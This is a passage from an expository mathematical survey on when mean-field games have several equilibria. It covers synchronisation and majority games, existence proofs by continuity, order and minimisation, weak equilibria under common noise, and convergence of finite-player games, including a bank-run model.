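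With an infinite horizon and η below ½, the expression for the threshold also gives the size of the majority in the game's two lopsided steady states. Smaller imbalances can oscillate around the even split for ever, with a period longer than 2π/√(1 − 4η²). Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, find a similar range of behaviour in another two-state model. It has periodic equilibria when players care about their long-run average cost, but when they discount the future, the paths spiral around the even split before settling on one side. A discount rate β in the follow-the-crowd equations has the same effect, since it adds βz to dz/dt and makes small swings grow like e^(βt/2).

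### Oscillating and synchronised populations in continuous space

Swinging equilibria do not depend on there being only two states. Cirant (2017), in *On the existence of oscillating solutions in non-monotone Mean-Field Games*, lets players move in a bounded region, where they start evenly spread and pay a running cost that depends on the density of players around them. Staying evenly spread is always an equilibrium. Suppose the cost falls as density rises, at rate a near the even spread, and let σ be the strength of the diffusion. Random movement smooths out any pattern in the population, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how quickly it does this to the two broadest patterns. If a lies between σ²λ₁ and σ²λ₂, new equilibria branch off at the horizons

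T_n = [nπ − arctan(ω/(σλ₁))]/ω, where ω = √(λ₁(a − σ²λ₁)).

On an interval of length 1, λ₁ is π² and λ₂ is 4π². With σ = 1 and a = 20, new equilibria branch off at horizons of about 0.23, 0.55 and 0.86, and then about every 0.31 after that. When the horizon is close to T_n, the population in these equilibria is slightly denser near one end of the interval, and the denser end switches n − 1 times.

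If we replace σλ₁ with 2η and aλ₁ with 1, T₁ equals the critical horizon T_c of Hajek and Livesay. Diffusion disperses a crowd in one part of the interval, just as background switching shrinks a majority in one state.

Cirant's theorem describes only small oscillations near each T_n. Numerical experiments suggest that the oscillations persist far from the T_n, though there is no proof. A sequel, *The variational structure and time-periodic solutions for mean-field games systems* (2018), finds equilibria that repeat forever, even though the rules of the game do not change with time.

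In 2012 Yin, Mehta, Meyn and Shanbhag proposed the game of oscillators that inspired Hajek and Livesay's. Each player steers an oscillator's phase, a point on a circle, which is also subject to random shocks. Players are penalised for steering and for being out of phase with the others. If the penalty for steering is high, the phases stay evenly spread. Below a critical penalty, the even spread remains an equilibrium, but synchronised equilibria also exist.

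*Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game* (Carmona, Cormier and Soner, 2022) gave the first rigorous analysis of a version with discounted costs. The game is named after the physicist Kuramoto's model of coupled oscillators, which follow fixed rules and do not optimise. A player at phase x has a running cost of half the square of the steering speed plus κ times the population average of 1 − cos(x − x′), where x′ is another player's phase. The discount rate is β and the noise level is σ.

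The threshold for synchronisation comes from following a small lean once round the best-response map:

1. Let r be the average of cos x, which is 0 for an even spread and 1 if everybody is at phase 0. Suppose players expect a small positive r that does not change over time.
2. A player at x then faces a running cost of κ(1 − r cos x). To a first approximation, the expected total cost varies with x as −κr cos x/(β + σ²/2).
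3. Players steer towards lower cost. Noise works against them, and the density settles at a level proportional to 1 + 2κr cos x/(σ²(β + σ²/2)).
4. The average of cos x under this density is κr/(βσ² + σ⁴/2).

The lean has been multiplied by κ/κ_c, where κ_c = βσ² + σ⁴/2. It grows when κ > κ_c, and Carmona, Cormier and Soner prove that synchronised steady states exist for every κ above κ_c. With β = 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 raises κ_c from 1.5 to 12.

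The number of synchronised states took longer to establish. Numerical experiments had led Carmona, Cormier and Soner to conjecture that the whole best-response curve bends downward. Cesaroni and Cirant (2023), in *Stationary equilibria and their stability in a Kuramoto MFG with strong interaction*, showed in a closely related model that the synchronised state is unique up to rotation when the interaction is strong. Munoz (2026), in *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game*, then proved the conjecture. A curve that starts at zero and always bends downward can meet the line "result = guess" at most once more, so there is exactly one synchronised steady state up to rotation if κ is above κ_c and none otherwise. The theorem covers only equilibria that stay constant over time, so it doesn't rule out others that swing or spiral.

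In these models all oscillators are alike. *Kuramoto Mean Field Game with Intrinsic Frequencies* (Carmona and Cormier, 2025) instead gives each oscillator a natural speed drawn from a distribution, and its inequalities suggest a threshold that depends on this distribution.

### Which ingredients are necessary

All the examples so far combine a reward for alignment, enough time to act on it, and little or no individual noise, but several equilibria can arise without all three.

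When each player has a single best response, a mean-field game can have several equilibria only if it rewards alignment in some way, since there is then only one equilibrium under the Lasry-Lions condition. *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (Bardi and Fischer, 2017) shows that the sign of the interaction can decide whether there are several. It considers players on a line, with a running cost of αx times the population's mean position and a final cost of βx times that mean. There is one equilibrium if α > 0 and β ≥ 0, and in the paper's examples there are several if α ≤ 0 and β < 0.

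The reward can be indirect, however. Cirant also treats two populations that avoid each other, as in Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Suppose that an extra unit of density of one's own group adds 1 to an agent's cost and an extra unit of the other group adds 2, so that agents dislike crowds of either group. If one group's density rises by one unit somewhere and the other's falls by the same amount, the first group's cost there falls by 1. Separation can therefore reinforce itself, and the even mixture may no longer be the only equilibrium.

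A reward for alignment is not sufficient for several equilibria either. In the earlier example, players want to end up near the average position, yet the equilibrium is unique.

Bardi and Fischer give an example with three equilibria for every horizon T > 0. Players on a line choose any speed between −1 and 1 at no cost, and their final cost is −M·x, where x is their final position and M is the population's final mean. Let the initial mean be zero. If players expect any positive M, they all move right at full speed, and the final mean is T. If they expect any negative M, they all move left at full speed, and the final mean is −T. If they expect M = 0, they are indifferent, so they can all stay put, which keeps the mean at zero.

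Now suppose that moving at speed v costs c₀v². The best speed is M/(2c₀) if this is between −1 and 1, so a small M no longer makes everyone move at full speed. If the initial mean is zero, the response to M is TM/(2c₀) until the speed reaches its limit. When T < 2c₀, there is one equilibrium. When T = 2c₀ and the initial mean is zero, there are infinitely many, because every M between −2c₀ and 2c₀ is its own response. When T > 2c₀, there are three if the initial mean is less than T − 2c₀ in absolute value. For example, with c₀ = ½, T = 2 and an initial mean of 0.5, the final mean can be 2.5, −0.5 or −1.5.

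So several equilibria require a long horizon only if players respond gradually to small changes in what they expect. Bardi and Fischer also prove that if the best speed changes at a bounded rate as the incentive to move changes, there is only one equilibrium when the horizon is short enough, whether or not players prefer to be near one another. They take the idea from a 2009 lecture by Lions.

In Bardi and Fischer's game, the critical horizon is 2c₀ regardless of the strength of the individual noise. Each player's final cost is linear in x, so random shocks with mean zero change neither the population's mean nor the player's incentive to move.

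Noise matters when it pulls the population back towards an even spread, as it does on the circle, in Cirant's bounded region and in the two-state games. The follow-the-crowd game shows why the threshold is η = ½. A small permanent majority m gives its members an advantage of at most m/(2η), since random jumps soon carry players out of the state they chose. A small permanent advantage z sustains a majority of at most z/(2η). Applying the best-response map once therefore multiplies a small majority by at most 1/(4η²), which is below 1 if η is above ½.

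The same calculation for the other games gives the factor by which a small lean away from an even start grows or shrinks in one trip:

| Game | Factor | Above 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority game | 2T | T > ½ |
| Majority game with background switching η | (1 − e^(−4ηT))/(2η) | η < ½ and T is long enough |
| Follow the crowd, η = 0 | (2T/π)² | T > π/2 |
| Players on a line, speed costs c₀v² | T/(2c₀) | T > 2c₀ |
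| Players on a line, free movement | infinite | always |
| Synchronisation game | κ/(βσ² + σ⁴/2) | κ > κ_c |

When a single bounded number describes the equilibrium and the map is continuous, a factor above 1 at the even split guarantees other equilibria on both sides of it, by the same argument as in the majority game. A factor below 1 at one equilibrium, however, does not rule out others far from it. In the majority game with m₀ = 0.2, the extra pair appears at −0.34 while the original equilibrium, at 0.74, remains stable.

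### With and without symmetry

When a game's rules and starting position are symmetric, equilibria come in sets, such as 0.87 and −0.87 in the majority game with an even start. On the circle, any rotation of a synchronised equilibrium is another equilibrium, so these equilibria form a continuum. Cesaroni and Cirant remark that this is expected, since nothing in the model favours a particular phase.

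The majority game can have several equilibria even without perfect symmetry. Changing the final cost from −x·M to −x·(M + h), with h > 0, gives state +1 a built-in advantage. With h = 0.1, T = 2 and an even start, there are still three equilibria, at M = 0.89, −0.14 and −0.84, though they are no longer mirror images. In the last, 92% of the players end up in state −1, despite its disadvantage. That equilibrium exists until h reaches about 0.31, nearly a third of the largest possible reward for matching the majority.

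Bias changes how the extra equilibria arise. In the symmetric game, they branch off from the even split as the horizon lengthens. In the biased game, as with an uneven start, they appear suddenly as a pair at some distance from the existing equilibrium, so someone tracking only that equilibrium would get no warning of them.

Other games have several equilibria without any symmetry. In an example by Graber, players on a line start at an average position m₀ and move until time T, and moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time. If their average final position is below zero, each player has a final cost equal to their own final position x, and otherwise there is no final cost. This works roughly like a tax on holdings that applies only if average holdings fall below some level. If the players expect the tax, they all move left at speed 1, which brings the average to m₀ − T, and if they don't,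 they stay where they are. If 0 ≤ m₀ < T, either expectation is correct when all players share it, so both outcomes are equilibria.

This example has two equilibria rather than three because the rule switches abruptly at zero. If the final cost changed continuously with the average, the best-response curve would also have to cross the line at a point between those two, giving a third equilibrium.

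Bardi and Fischer's free-movement game can also have several equilibria without symmetry. Suppose that players must move right at a speed between 1 and 2, that T = 1, and that the initial mean is −1.2. If players expect a negative final mean, they want to be as far left as possible, so they move at speed 1 and the mean reaches −0.2. If they expect a positive final mean, they move at speed 2 and the mean reaches 0.8.

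One way to choose among equilibria is to compare the players' average costs. This can't separate equilibria that are mirror images from an even start, because their average costs are the same, but it can separate those in Graber's example. There, staying put costs nothing and moving costs a player who starts at x a total of x − T/2, so on average the players are better off moving if m₀ is below T/2 and staying if it is above.

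## Existence proofs and the kinds of equilibrium they deliver

So far we have found equilibria by solving an equation for one number or by following an orbit. Most mean-field games cannot be solved in these ways, and without a uniqueness condition it is not obvious that they have an equilibrium. Mathematicians prove existence by continuity, order or minimisation. These methods require different assumptions about the game and can lead to different equilibria. With common noise, existence proofs also need a broader definition of equilibrium.

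### Fixed points from continuity

The majority game shows how the standard argument goes.

1. Choose a set of candidate paths. The final mean M lies between −1 and 1, so the advantage z is never larger than 2 in absolute value, and m never changes faster than 4 per unit of time. Take all paths that start at m₀, stay between −1 and 1 and respect this speed limit.
2. Check that the set is convex and compact. The average of two such paths is another one. Every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a path in the set, because the speed limit rules out ever faster wiggles.
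3. Check that the best-response map is continuous and sends the set into itself. A small change in the assumed path changes M a little, which changes z and the resulting path a little.
4. Apply Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional sets like this one. Some path in the set is its own best response.

Hajek and Livesay credit Gomes, Mohr and Souza with a proof of this kind for games with finitely many states.

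The argument never uses the length of the horizon, so it can't determine how many equilibria there are. It applies to the follow-the-crowd game without background switching both at T = 1, where the even split is the only equilibrium, and at T = 10, where there are seven. It also doesn't locate the equilibria. From an even start, the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the equilibrium in which the population never moves, which can be found without it. But when a single number between −1 and 1 describes the equilibrium, the best-response curve begins on or above the line "result = guess" and ends on or below it, so the number of equilibria is odd unless the curve touches the line somewhere without crossing it.

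The compactness assumption in an existence theorem can determine which equilibrium the theorem finds. The earlier game with final cost ½(x − 3M)² and T = ½ had no equilibrium when the starting mean was nonzero, because the final mean always differed from the guess by the same nonzero amount. If everyone starts at 1 and speed is capped at V, the candidate paths form a compact set, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone moves right at top speed and ends at 1 + V/2. The theorem is correct, but the equilibrium it finds exists only because of the cap, and doubling V doubles the distance everyone moves.

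General existence theorems avoid this by requiring the cost of effort to grow faster than anything a player can gain from position. Games with quadratic effort costs and quadratic final costs narrowly fail this condition. *Mean field games with common noise* (Carmona, Delarue and Lacker, 2014) gives an example of such a game that has no equilibrium, even under the wider definition the paper uses for common noise.

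### Why players may have to randomise

Schauder's theorem requires a single best response to each path. Suppose drivers choose between roads A and B, and a driver's cost on each road is the share of drivers using it. If they expect more than half to take A, they all take B. If they expect less than half to take A, they all take A. The best response jumps from one extreme to the other and in both cases differs from what drivers expected. If they expect exactly half to take A, they are indifferent, so any split is a best response, including the even split they expected.

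Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point even when the map sends each guess to a set of responses, provided that each set is convex and nonempty and that limits of best responses are again best responses. A well-known proof of Nash's theorem uses this approach. Convexity means that if two population paths both consist of best responses, so does their average. Randomising ensures this, because players who toss a coin between two optimal strategies produce the average path.

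In continuous time, a best response may exist only if players can randomise at every instant. Suppose a player starts at 0 on a line, must move at velocity +1 or −1, and incurs a loss of x² per unit of time at position x. By reversing direction every h units of time, the player stays within h of the origin and loses at most h² per unit of time. A smaller h is always better, but no strategy brings the loss to zero, so no best response exists. A relaxed control assigns a probability distribution over actions to each moment. Here it can give probability one half to each velocity, so the player moves at the average velocity of 0 and stays at the origin. Relaxed controls include the limits of ever faster switching, so the set of strategies becomes compact and a best response exists.

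Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, uses relaxed controls and Kakutani's theorem to prove existence under broad conditions, and then removes the randomisation. The second step requires that, for every mixture of actions, some single action gives the same drift and the same noise at no greater cost. For example, if the cost is v²/2, a player who mixes speeds 0 and 2 equally has an average speed of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of time, while moving steadily at speed 1 has a cost of ½. Replacing the mixture leaves the distribution of players unchanged at every moment, so the path is still an equilibrium, and each player's action now depends only on the time and their own state. The replacement fails in the example with speeds +1 and −1, because neither speed equals the average.

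### Fixed points from order

Games that reward imitation allow a different argument, one that does not need continuity. Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, consider players on a line whose costs depend on the population. They call one distribution higher than another if, for every point s, at least as many players are above s. A cost is submodular if moving up becomes more attractive when the population is higher:

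G(x̄, μ̄) − G(x, μ̄) ≤ G(x̄, μ) − G(x, μ) whenever x̄ ≥ x and μ̄ is higher than μ.

The best-response map is then increasing, so a higher forecast leads to a higher population. To see why, suppose one player responds optimally to a low forecast and another to a high one, both face the same random shocks, and the low-forecast player is sometimes above the other. If they exchange paths during those times, the high-forecast player always follows the upper path and the low-forecast player always follows the lower. The high-forecast player had already made the best choice, so going higher cannot benefit that player. Going higher is worth even less under the low forecast, so the low-forecast player does at least as well on the lower path. But each player has only one best response, so the low-forecast player must have been on the lower path all along.

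The rest follows from Tarski's theorem. An increasing map from a complete lattice into itself (an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound) has a smallest and a largest fixed point.

A one-shot game shows what this means in practice. People decide whether to adopt a messaging app, and each adopts if they expect enough others to do so:

| Share of people | Adopt if they expect at least |
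|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 10% | never |

If the forecast starts at 0%, the lowest possible value, and is repeatedly replaced by the response to it, it rises to 10%, 20% and 30%, then stays at 30%. Starting from 100%, it falls to 90%, 80% and 70%, then stays at 70%. So 30% is the smallest equilibrium and 70% is the largest. There is also an equilibrium at 50%, which neither sequence reaches, although a first forecast of 55% would lead to it. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to this game because the response jumps at every threshold.

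An equilibrium still exists when there are such jumps, but the iteration may not reach one. Suppose 25% adopt regardless, another 25% have thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 50%, 30% have a threshold of exactly 50%, and the rest never adopt. Starting from zero, the forecasts are 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, approaching 50% without reaching it. But 50% is not an equilibrium, because a forecast of 50% brings in the group with that threshold and raises adoption to 80%. The only equilibrium is 80%. For this reason, Dianetti and colleagues assume continuous costs when they prove that the iteration converges to an equilibrium, though not when they prove that one exists.

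In one example, the final cost jumps when the population's final mean crosses zero. Moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time, and the final cost at position x is (x − 1)² if that mean is at least zero and x² otherwise. If everybody starts at −0.5 and T = 1, the players end at 0.5 in one equilibrium and at about −0.17 in the other.

The majority game is also increasing, since a larger M raises z and a larger z raises m. With 60% starting in +1 and T = 2, the iteration from the top gives final means of 1, 0.911, 0.900, 0.898, and the iteration from the bottom gives −1, −0.867, −0.839, −0.833. These sequences converge to the equilibria at 0.90 and −0.83, and every other equilibrium must lie between them. This bound holds even if nobody knows how many equilibria there are, although here it only places the final share in +1 between 8% and 95%. If the two sequences had converged to the same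 limit, the equilibrium would have been unique. The same bounds apply to whole paths. In the follow-the-crowd game with seven equilibria, the largest drifts towards +1 and stays there, the smallest is its mirror image, and the swinging equilibria lie in between.

Dianetti and colleagues point out that in general neither the largest nor the smallest equilibrium necessarily has the lowest expected cost, but that the largest does if a higher population lowers everybody's costs, as it does in the app game.

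*A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to finite-state games in discrete time, to games in which players choose when to stop, and to some games with common noise. But the method needs an order in which "higher" makes sense. The synchronisation game has no such order, because a player who keeps moving in one direction around a circle comes back to the start.

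### Fixed points from minimisation

In a potential mean-field game, the equilibrium conditions are the first-order conditions of one minimisation problem, so finding a minimum proves existence. The majority game is of this type. Switching costs the population z²(1 − m)/4 per unit of time while players move to +1, and if we write r = √(1 − m), this equals (dr/dt)². The cheapest way to reach a given final mean M is therefore to change r at a constant rate. For M ≥ m₀, the function to minimise is

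J(M) = (√(1 − m₀) − √(1 − M))²/T − M²/2,

and for M < m₀ the signs of m₀ and M under the roots are reversed. Setting the derivative to zero gives √((1 − m₀)/(1 − M)) = 1 + MT, which is the equilibrium condition from before.

The last term is −M²/2, although the players' average final cost is −M². Raising the mean by a small amount δ means moving a share δ/2 of the population from −1 to +1. Each of those players gains 2M, for a total of Mδ, which is also the increase in M²/2. The average cost also includes the move's effect on everyone else, which individual players ignore. Minimising J is therefore not the same as finding the best outcome for the population.

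With m₀ = 0.2 and T = 2, J is lowest at the equilibrium M = 0.90, where it is about −0.238. It has another local minimum of about −0.111 at M = −0.83, and the equilibrium at M = −0.07, where J is about 0.006, is the top of the ridge between the two. Cecchin and Dianetti describe the general pattern, in which every minimiser is an equilibrium but some equilibria are only stationary points. A proof by minimisation therefore finds only the minimisers, and some researchers also use the minimiser as a selection rule.

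Minimising a potential doesn't require players to imitate one another. The minority game, where iterating the best response jumped back and forth without settling, also has a potential, with +M²/2 in place of −M²/2. But many games have no potential. For example, if players in a plane want to be a quarter turn away from the direction of the population's mean, no single function has the required slopes.

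### Common noise and weak equilibria

Under common noise, a candidate equilibrium must specify a path for every possible history of the shocks. Carmona and colleagues explain that the set of such candidates is too large for the usual compactness argument. The equilibrium condition also involves conditional distributions, which can change abruptly when the joint distribution of states and shocks changes only a little.

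The proof avoids the continuity problem by first replacing the common noise with a coarse version that has finitely many scenarios. At level n, it divides the horizon into 2ⁿ periods and sorts the common shock in each period into n classes, so level 3 has 3⁸ = 6,561 scenarios. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium at every level, and the proof refines the grid and takes a limit.

Something can get lost in that limit. Draw a number U at random between 0 and 1 and look at its k-th binary digit. U determines the digit, however large k is. But as k grows, the joint distribution of U and the digit approaches that of U and a separate coin toss. In the same way, the population path depends only on the common noise at each level of the grid, yet in the limit it may contain randomness of its own. Carmona and colleagues therefore define a weak mean-field equilibrium as a random population path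 μ, together with a strategy for the representative player, such that:

1. the player's starting state and individual noise are independent of the common noise B and of μ;
2. at each time the player knows the past of their own noise, of B and of μ, and may also randomise, but has no other information about the future;
3. the strategy is optimal for a player with this information;
4. given B and μ, the player's noise, actions and states have the distribution that μ describes.

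An equilibrium is strong if B alone determines μ. Carmona and colleagues prove that a weak equilibrium exists when the costs are continuous and satisfy the growth condition above. It is unique and strong if the Lasry-Lions condition holds, the population affects only the players' rewards and each player has a single best response. Without these extra conditions, a strong equilibrium may not exist. Suppose players have no reason to move, but the strength of the common shock depends on the population's mean m, so that dm = σ₀(m) dB. Barlow found continuous functions σ₀, bounded and bounded away from zero, for which B does not determine m.

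In *Mean field games with common noise via Malliavin calculus*, Tangpi and Wang (2024) obtain strong equilibria directly for some games in which players respond to the distribution conditional on only the current value of the common noise, not its whole history. Malliavin calculus measures how a random quantity responds to small changes in the noise, and bounds on these responses supply the missing compactness.

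Weak equilibria also matter when there is no common noise, because μ may still be random. For example, the majority game with an even start and T = 2 has equilibria at 0.87, 0 and −0.87. Suppose a coin is tossed in public at time 0, and everybody expects 0.87 after heads and −0.87 after tails. Each player's strategy is optimal given the coin, and the population does what the players expect. Anyone who missed the toss can infer it from the direction in which people start to move. The result is a weak equilibrium that is a random mixture of two ordinary ones.

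If the coin is tossed at time 1 instead, neither state has an expected advantage before the toss, so nobody switches and the split stays even. After the toss, the players are in a majority game with one unit of time left, whose lopsided equilibria have final means of about 0.62 and −0.62. This too is a weak equilibrium, but it can't be a mixture of ordinary equilibria, because no ordinary equilibrium of the full game ends at either value. A path that was certain to stay flat until time 1 and then rise to 0.62 would not be an equilibrium, because players would anticipate the rise and start switching earlier. Varying the time of the toss can produce any final majority between 0 and 0.87.

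Lacker discovered the effect in a game where players on a line move freely at speeds between −1 and 1 and earn their final position times the population's final mean. With T = 2 and everybody starting at 0, the ordinary equilibria have final means of −2, 0 and 2, while an equilibrium with a coin toss at time 1 has a final mean of −1 or 1. Lacker also proves that weak equilibria are exactly the mixtures of ordinary ones if each path has a single best response that players can compute without knowing the path's future. This condition holds, for example, if rewards depend only on a player's current action and the current population. It fails in both coin-toss games because the reward depends on where the population ends up.

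Djete (2026), in *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise*, keeps the same combination of relaxed controls and random paths but drops the assumption that players are interchangeable. Each player has a label, the labels determine how strongly one player affects another, and players react to the density of others nearby. Relaxed equilibria exist if the costs are continuous and individual noise is present everywhere, and under a convexity condition players do not need to randomise. Without common noise, the game has at least one equilibrium with a non-random path, though others may have random paths.

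### What existence leaves open

In the majority game with m₀ = 0.2 and T = 2, minimising J leads to the equilibrium at 0.90, while iterating from the lowest forecast leads to −0.83. Schauder's theorem applies to the same game but doesn't distinguish between these two and the one at −0.07. The equilibrium found thus depends on the analyst's choice of proof, which the players know nothing about. If a paper then calculates the effects of a tax at that equilibrium, its result may also depend on the proof.

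Lacker remarks that existence theorems based on relaxed controls, like most others in the field, give little insight into how to compute solutions. Proving that a mean-field game has an equilibrium also doesn't determine what a finite population does. For example, none of these theorems identifies the mean-field path that the single closed-loop equilibrium of the N-player majority game approaches as N grows.

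## Which mean-field equilibria large finite games approach

All three equilibria of the majority game give approximate Nash equilibria of the N-player game, so this property cannot distinguish them. It might be possible to distinguish them by starting from exact Nash equilibria of the finite games instead. Given one such equilibrium for each number of players N, the convergence problem is to determine whether the population paths approach a limit as N grows, and whether that limit is a mean-field equilibrium.

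Lasry and Lions intended the mean-field model as a limit of finite games, but for years there were few proofs of convergence. Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, lists mainly results for stationary problems with a special structure, and one for games with finitely many states that requires a short time horizon.

### Limits exist, and they are mean-field equilibria

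Fischer's own proof covers players who move continuously in space over a finite horizon and use open-loop strategies. It starts from a Nash equilibrium for each N and has three steps.

1. **Find a limit.** For each N, record what fraction of the players had each combination of noise, actions and states over the whole game. The record is random because the noise is. If efforts and starting states are not too extreme, these records cannot spread out without bound as N grows, so some subsequence of them converges.
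2. **Check that the limit is consistent.** In every finite game, each player's state obeys the same equation of motion, which may involve the distribution of all the players. The equation still holds in the limit, so the limiting strategies do produce the limiting path.
3. **Check that the limit is optimal.** Suppose some strategy did better than the limiting one by an amount δ when the population follows the limiting path. Give that strategy to one player in the N-player game. One player hardly moves the population, and the others do not react because their strategies are open-loop, so for large N this player would gain nearly δ. But nobody can gain by deviating from a Nash equilibrium, so no such strategy exists.

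Step 3 requires the limiting path to be non-random, which Fischer calls a strong hypothesis. It holds, for example, when the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed. If the path is random, players may learn about it as the game goes on, and their best response depends on what they know and when.

Random limits can occur even without an outside source of randomness. In the majority game, for example, open-loop strategies may depend on everybody's noise, so all the players could use the random clock that governs player 1's jumps as their coin toss, however large N is. Lacker therefore replaced Fischer's hypothesis with a wider definition of equilibrium, the weak mean-field equilibrium, and proved that every limit of approximate open-loop equilibria is of this kind, with or without common noise. The result holds even when players use all the information in the game and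 follow different strategies, which settled a conjecture of Lasry and Lions.

Lacker also proved the converse, that every weak mean-field equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of approximate equilibria. The strategies in that sequence may be complicated and may have to differ between players. Together, the two theorems show that weak mean-field equilibria are exactly the limits of approximate equilibria. Any selection among them therefore has to come from exact equilibria of the finite games.

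Closed-loop strategies are harder to handle because other players may react to a deviation, which undermines step 3. Lacker (2018), *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit*, showed that, on average, one player's deviation still barely changes the distribution when N is large, provided that individual noise never vanishes. Cardaliaguet and Delarue explain that the noise prevents players from guessing whether somebody has deviated. The limits are again weak mean-field equilibria, but the theorem does not give a speed of convergence. Cardaliaguet and Delarue knew of no results without individual noise and cite an example in which closed-loop convergence fails.

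Lacker and Le Flem extended the closed-loop theorem to games with common noise in *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021), and they too proved a converse. Djete obtained similar results for games in which players also respond to one another's actions.

All these proofs rely on compactness, which guarantees that some subsequence converges but does not identify its limit. In the majority game with 60% starting in +1 and T = 2, compactness alone does not rule out N-player equilibria that end near 0.90 for even N and near −0.83 for odd N, that end near −0.07 for every N, or that switch at random between the three values. If the mean-field game has only one weak equilibrium, every convergent subsequence must have that limit, so the whole sequence converges to it. Otherwise, identifying the limits requires studying the exact equilibria of the finite games.

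### A bank run with unreachable equilibria

Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2019), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, did this for a game modelled on bank runs. Each of n clients has a deposit that earns interest at rate r until the client withdraws it. Clients who are still in when the bank fails lose everything. Client i believes that the bank fails at the rate

Yᵢ(t) + c · (number of other clients who have left)/n.

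Here Yᵢ is a private signal that never falls over time, and c > 0 measures how much the others' withdrawals matter. The signals are independent draws from one distribution. Staying is worthwhile as long as the perceived failure rate is below r, so each client leaves when the rate reaches r. All clients can see how many others have left. Every departure makes staying less attractive, which is the opposite of the Lasry-Lions condition.

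In an infinite population, suppose a share u has left by time t. The clients who want to be out are those with signals of at least r − cu, and their share is

R(u) = 1 − F(r − cu),

where F(y) is the share of signals no greater than y at that time. The equilibrium condition is R(u) = u, so R is a best-response map. Its slope is α = c·f(r − cu), where f is the density of the signals, and it is large when many clients have signals near the threshold. Over time, an equilibrium is any path that never falls and satisfies the condition at every moment.

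Nutz and colleagues classify the solutions by how the graph of R meets the line "result = guess":

| How R meets the line | Name in the paper | Is it a limit of exact n-player equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow crossing, from above to below | increasing-transversal | Always |
| Touching without crossing | tangential | Sometimes |
| Steep crossing, from below to above with α > 1 | strongly decreasing-transversal | Never |

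Let G(k) be the number of clients whose signals are high enough to make them leave if k others have left, and call G(k) − k the surplus. Suppose exactly k clients have left in equilibrium. Each of them sees k − 1 other departures and is right to leave, and each of the remaining n − k clients sees k departures and is right to stay. This requires G(k − 1) = G(k) = k, so the surplus is 1 at k − 1 and 0 at k.

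When k increases by 1, the surplus loses 1 and gains the number of clients whom the extra departure pushes over the threshold, which is α on average. The surplus therefore drifts by α − 1 per step and never falls by more than 1 in a single step.

Near a shallow crossing, the surplus starts well above zero and ends well below it. Since it can fall by only one unit at a time, it must pass from 1 to 0 somewhere in between, which gives an equilibrium. The probability that an equilibrium exists close to the crossing approaches 1 as n grows.

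Near a steep crossing, the surplus starts well below zero and ends well above it. It can go up by several units at once, so it can jump over zero altogether. Even if it does not, an equilibrium requires it to get above zero and then step back down from 1 to 0 against the drift, which takes luck. Nutz and colleagues prove that the expected number of equilibria near the crossing approaches

e^(−α) / |1 − α|.

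The factor 1/|1 − α| is the expected number of values of k at which the surplus is zero, and e^(−α) is the probability that the last departure made nobody else cross the threshold. The probability that any equilibrium exists there is at most the product of these two factors, which is 0.135 for α = 2 and 0.025 for α = 3. When α is slightly above 1, the product exceeds 1 and is useless as a bound, but a separate calculation shows that the probability is still below 1.

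In one example from Nutz and colleagues, r = c = 1 and the signals stay constant until a final date, when everybody leaves. The density of the signals is triangular on the interval from 0 to 1, with its peak at ½. The mean-field game has equilibria in which nobody, half or all of the clients leave, and the slope at one half is 2. They drew samples of 10,000 clients and looked for exact equilibria in each. Only about 12.5% of the samples had one near one half.

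Nutz and colleagues checked whether this depends on the assumption that clients ignore their own withdrawal when they judge the bank. They dropped the condition G(k − 1) = k, so that the surplus only has to equal zero somewhere. In the tent example, their formula then gives a probability of about 59%, which is higher but still below 1.

Finite games may or may not approach a solution where R only touches the line. Let r = c = 1 again, and let each client's signal be 2 or ½ with equal probability. Clients with signal 2 leave at once. If exactly half have left, the rest perceive a failure rate of ½ + ½ = 1, which is exactly the threshold. In a finite population, the number of clients with signal 2 is about as likely to be above n/2 as below it. If it is below n/2, the others can stay, and if it is n/2 or more, everybody leaves. So in the equilibrium with the fewest departures, either about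 half the clients leave or all of them do, each with a probability that approaches ½. No sequence of exact equilibria approaches one half with certainty. The limit can therefore be random even in a game with no common noise and no public coin.

In another example the signals lie evenly between ½ and 1, and the equilibrium in which nobody leaves is again a point where R touches the line. This equilibrium is a limit of finite-game equilibria because no signal reaches r, so nobody has a reason to leave first, whatever the number of clients. But touching points are exceptional. Nutz and colleagues prove that adding a suitable, arbitrarily small constant to all the signals removes them.

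The steep crossing is a mean-field equilibrium, but it depends on the population being infinite. In an infinite population, the share of clients with signals above the threshold is exactly what the distribution implies. With finitely many clients, the share differs slightly from that value, and the error grows because each departure at α = 2 causes two more on average.

Still, the error is small at first. Suppose that in the tent example the 5,000 clients with the highest signals leave and the other 5,000 stay. The dividing signal will typically differ from ½ by about 0.0025, so the clients who have chosen wrongly misjudge a failure rate of 1 by about a quarter of a percent. The half-and-half outcome can last if they ignore such small mistakes, but if even a few of them correct theirs, a run or a return to full deposits is likely.

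The counting argument also relies on each client making an all-or-nothing choice. Players in the majority game instead choose switching rates that vary smoothly with their expectations, so the argument does not settle whether the equilibrium at −0.07 is a limit of finite-game equilibria, even though the best-response map has a slope of 3.3 there.

### Finite equilibria with no infinite counterpart

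Convergence can also fail in the opposite way, when a finite game has equilibria that do not resemble any mean-field equilibrium. Graber constructs games in which this happens even though the mean-field equilibrium is unique. In one such game, all players start at 0 on a line and can move for one unit of time. Moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time. Player i has a final cost of σᵢ·x, where x is the player's final position and σᵢ is the average of the cubes of the other players' final positions. Player i's best final position is −σᵢ.

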